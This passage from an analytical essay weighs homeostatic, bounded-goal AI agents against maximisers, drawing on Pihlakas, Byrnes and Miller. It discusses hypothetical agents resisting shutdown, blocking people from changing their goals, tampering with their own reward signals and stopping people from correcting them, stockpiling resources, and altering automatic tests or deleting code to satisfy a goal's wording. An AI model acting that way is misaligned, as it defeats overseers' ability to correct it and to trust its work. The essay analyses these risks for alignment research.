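Pihlakas replies to the commenter that creating a tireless copy has a drawback, since the original agent would be responsible for whatever the copy did. He adds that protection should itself have diminishing returns, and that the person who asked for 100 paperclips probably wants to take them away, not have them guarded for ever. These are reasonable design requirements, but they don't follow from giving a need an upper limit. Pihlakas himself presents homeostasis as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

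In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that agents seek resources and options when they have preferences about the future, especially weeks or months ahead, because what they gather then has time to become useful. An agent that cares only about the next hour has little reason to build a reserve, whether or not its goal has an upper limit. But he thinks that an agent with no preferences about the future wouldn't accomplish much, and that less cautious companies would soon build agents that did.

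### Would it resist being switched off?

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) treats the agent in homeostatic reinforcement learning as having a vulnerable body. Whether an agent that has to keep its body intact will resist being switched off depends on how the designer scores being off.

Suppose the agent gets one point for every step on which its body is within limits, and multiplies later rewards by 0.99 for each step of delay. Its future is worth up to 100 points, and it would give up nearly that much to avoid being switched off. With Pihlakas's formula, the reward is never above zero. If being off counts as zero, the agent can't do better by staying on, and might even try to get itself switched off. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, where reward is a fall in drive, a hungry agent that was switched off would lose the reward it expects from eating,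 while an agent at its set point would have nothing to gain by staying on. An active inference agent that expects to have a working body would presumably resist being switched off whatever its condition, because it is built to avoid being without power.

So designers could remove this reason to resist being switched off if they could control exactly how the agent values being off. But the agent would still have another reason to resist if its target were outside its body. For example, an agent whose goal is to keep a patient's temperature at 37°C, even after the agent is switched off, can meet that goal only by staying on, whether or not it has hunger or even a body.

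Pihlakas expects homeostatic agents to accept correction more easily than maximisers do, because their design assumes that people may change their targets. His expectation depends mostly on that assumption, since an agent that plans ahead with its present target can predict that a new one would lead it away from the old one, and so has a reason to prevent the change. He acknowledges that the details still need to be worked out and tested, and lists tests of whether agents accept changes to their goals among the benchmarks he has yet to build.

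### Altering the signal

Mice came to prefer flavours paired with the silencing of their hunger neurons, although this didn't feed them. People similarly use drugs to relieve distress without changing what caused it. An artificial agent could do the same if it found a way to change its battery reading without charging the battery. A permanently fixed reward function wouldn't prevent this, because it would still take the false reading as an input.

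An upper limit on reward makes this kind of tampering somewhat less dangerous. An agent that can set its reward to any number has reason to keep increasing it, while an agent whose battery falsely reads "full" already has the best possible value. It would probably stop recharging and soon shut down. But if it could plan ahead, it might keep itself running and stop people from correcting the reading, in order to preserve that value.

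Animals have bodily signals that can be checked against each other, which partly protects them from tampering. When mice drink salt water, their thirst neurons become less active, then more active again after about a minute. A robot could similarly compare its battery gauge with the voltage at its motors. Such checks make tampering harder but don't prevent it, since animals with many of them can still become addicted to drugs.

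Caring for someone else creates a related problem. Yoshida and Man's agents judged their partner's energy from its outward expression, so an agent with enough options could change the expression instead of supplying food. The experiments on language models don't address these problems, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose let the models change the levels only by consuming.

### Are animal brains evidence that alignment is possible?

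The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller compares genes to people, and brains to the AI systems people might build. Genes can't see, plan or learn within a lifetime, yet they build brains that can, and most of those brains lead animals to feed themselves, avoid predators, choose suitable mates and care for their young. At best, his comparison is a working example of a simple process directing a much more capable one. Miller attributes the genes' success to many specific drives and doubts that a single master goal would work as well.

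Miller concludes cautiously that people may not get as many attempts with powerful AI systems as evolution had with animals. The animals alive today descend from the successes, and vast numbers of others died because their brains rewarded the wrong things. These failures are less clear evidence of how hard it is to get the rewards right, since evolution solves every problem by trial and error, including ones that an engineer would find easy. But this also makes evolution's successes less encouraging, because elimination over millions of generations can produce good drives without leaving a method that an engineer could follow.

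Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and others draw an analogy with contraception. For hundreds of millions of years, selection favoured whatever led to more surviving offspring. Humans eventually came to understand this, and many used their understanding to have sex without having children. Similarly, training might produce an AI system that understands exactly what its training selected for but pursues a different goal, and the difference might not appear until the system has new options.

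One reply is that natural selection couldn't inspect a brain, explain its purpose or correct an individual halfway through life, while developers can at least try to do these things with AI systems. Another is that human drives spread human genes extremely well for most of history and helped produce a population of eight billion. The second reply is true but not very reassuring, because the argument is about failures that appear only after a long success.

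Much of the disagreement is over what to compare people's desires with. Contraception looks like a serious failure if we compare them with reproductive success, but much less so if we compare them with inborn drives, because couples who use contraception still want sex and affection, and most parents love the children they have. The comparison with drives is closer to the position of a developer who writes a reward directly, while the comparison with reproductive success better fits one who selects systems by their results and discovers afterwards what goals they have.

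Byrnes expects programmers to write the reward function of a brain-like AI, doing the job that evolution did for animals. Contraception would then be a warning that a capable learner can satisfy the reward and miss the purpose its designers had in mind. He holds that nobody knows what the reward function should be. Needs for energy and warmth wouldn't be enough, because they don't refer to people. Yoshida and Man's agents rarely shared food when only their own needs counted toward their reward. Human drives do produce some concern for others, but Byrnes's account of how is still largely speculative.

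He also doubts that developers could rely on finding mistakes by inspecting what the system had learned. The system might have millions of concepts, many of them hard to describe, and they would keep changing as it ran. A company that kept stopping to examine them could fall behind competitors that didn't.

The best reply to Byrnes is that current language models usually follow instructions sensibly, although nobody wrote a formula for good sense. Byrnes answers that these models got most of their abilities by imitating human text, and that a brain-like AI wouldn't learn that way. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that the reward problem is unsolvable, and he doesn't claim that it is. It is also uncertain whether anyone will build a brain-like AI. He guesses that a superintelligent one will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but says it could be sooner or later.

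### The language-model agents of 2026

Developers first train today's language-model agents to predict text, then reinforce answers and actions that score well. These agents have no metabolism or internal reserve that runs down while they wait, so hunger can't make them resist being switched off. The argument about a vulnerable body applies only to machines that have one. Byrnes's problem of writing an entire set of innate drives likewise applies mainly to designs that nobody has built.

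The arguments about reserves, shutdown and tampering also apply to goals that aren't modelled on bodily needs, because they depend on an agent having a goal and some way to affect whether it is met. An agent with a month-long project may do better by keeping spare computing power and staying on until it finishes. An agent scored by automatic tests could alter the tests instead of fixing the program. An agent can also meet the wording of a goal but miss its purpose without falsifying anything. Byrnes gives the example of a coding agent that is asked to make sure a file has no memory leaks and deletes all the code in it. He thinks current models usually avoid this but sometimes might not. As developers rely more on reinforcement, an agent's good behaviour can depend less on imitation alone, and the choice of reward matters more.

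Whether goals with upper limits would help these agents is untested. In *BioBlue*, the target was an instruction in the prompt. Nobody had trained the models to find excess unrewarding, as a full animal does, so their failures aren't evidence against agents trained with real limits. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that training often combines goals in a simple weighted sum, which can favour pursuing one and neglecting the rest. They propose rewards with diminishing returns or upper limits instead. A commenter on Pihlakas's post suggests training a model on five quite different tasks at once, so that it has to divide its time between them. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one with a simple weighted sum and one with limits, and then give both an unfamiliar task with several limits and an easy way to stockpile. If the copy trained with limits consumed the right amount but stockpiled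 as much as the other, it would have learned when to stop consuming but not when to stop protecting its supply.
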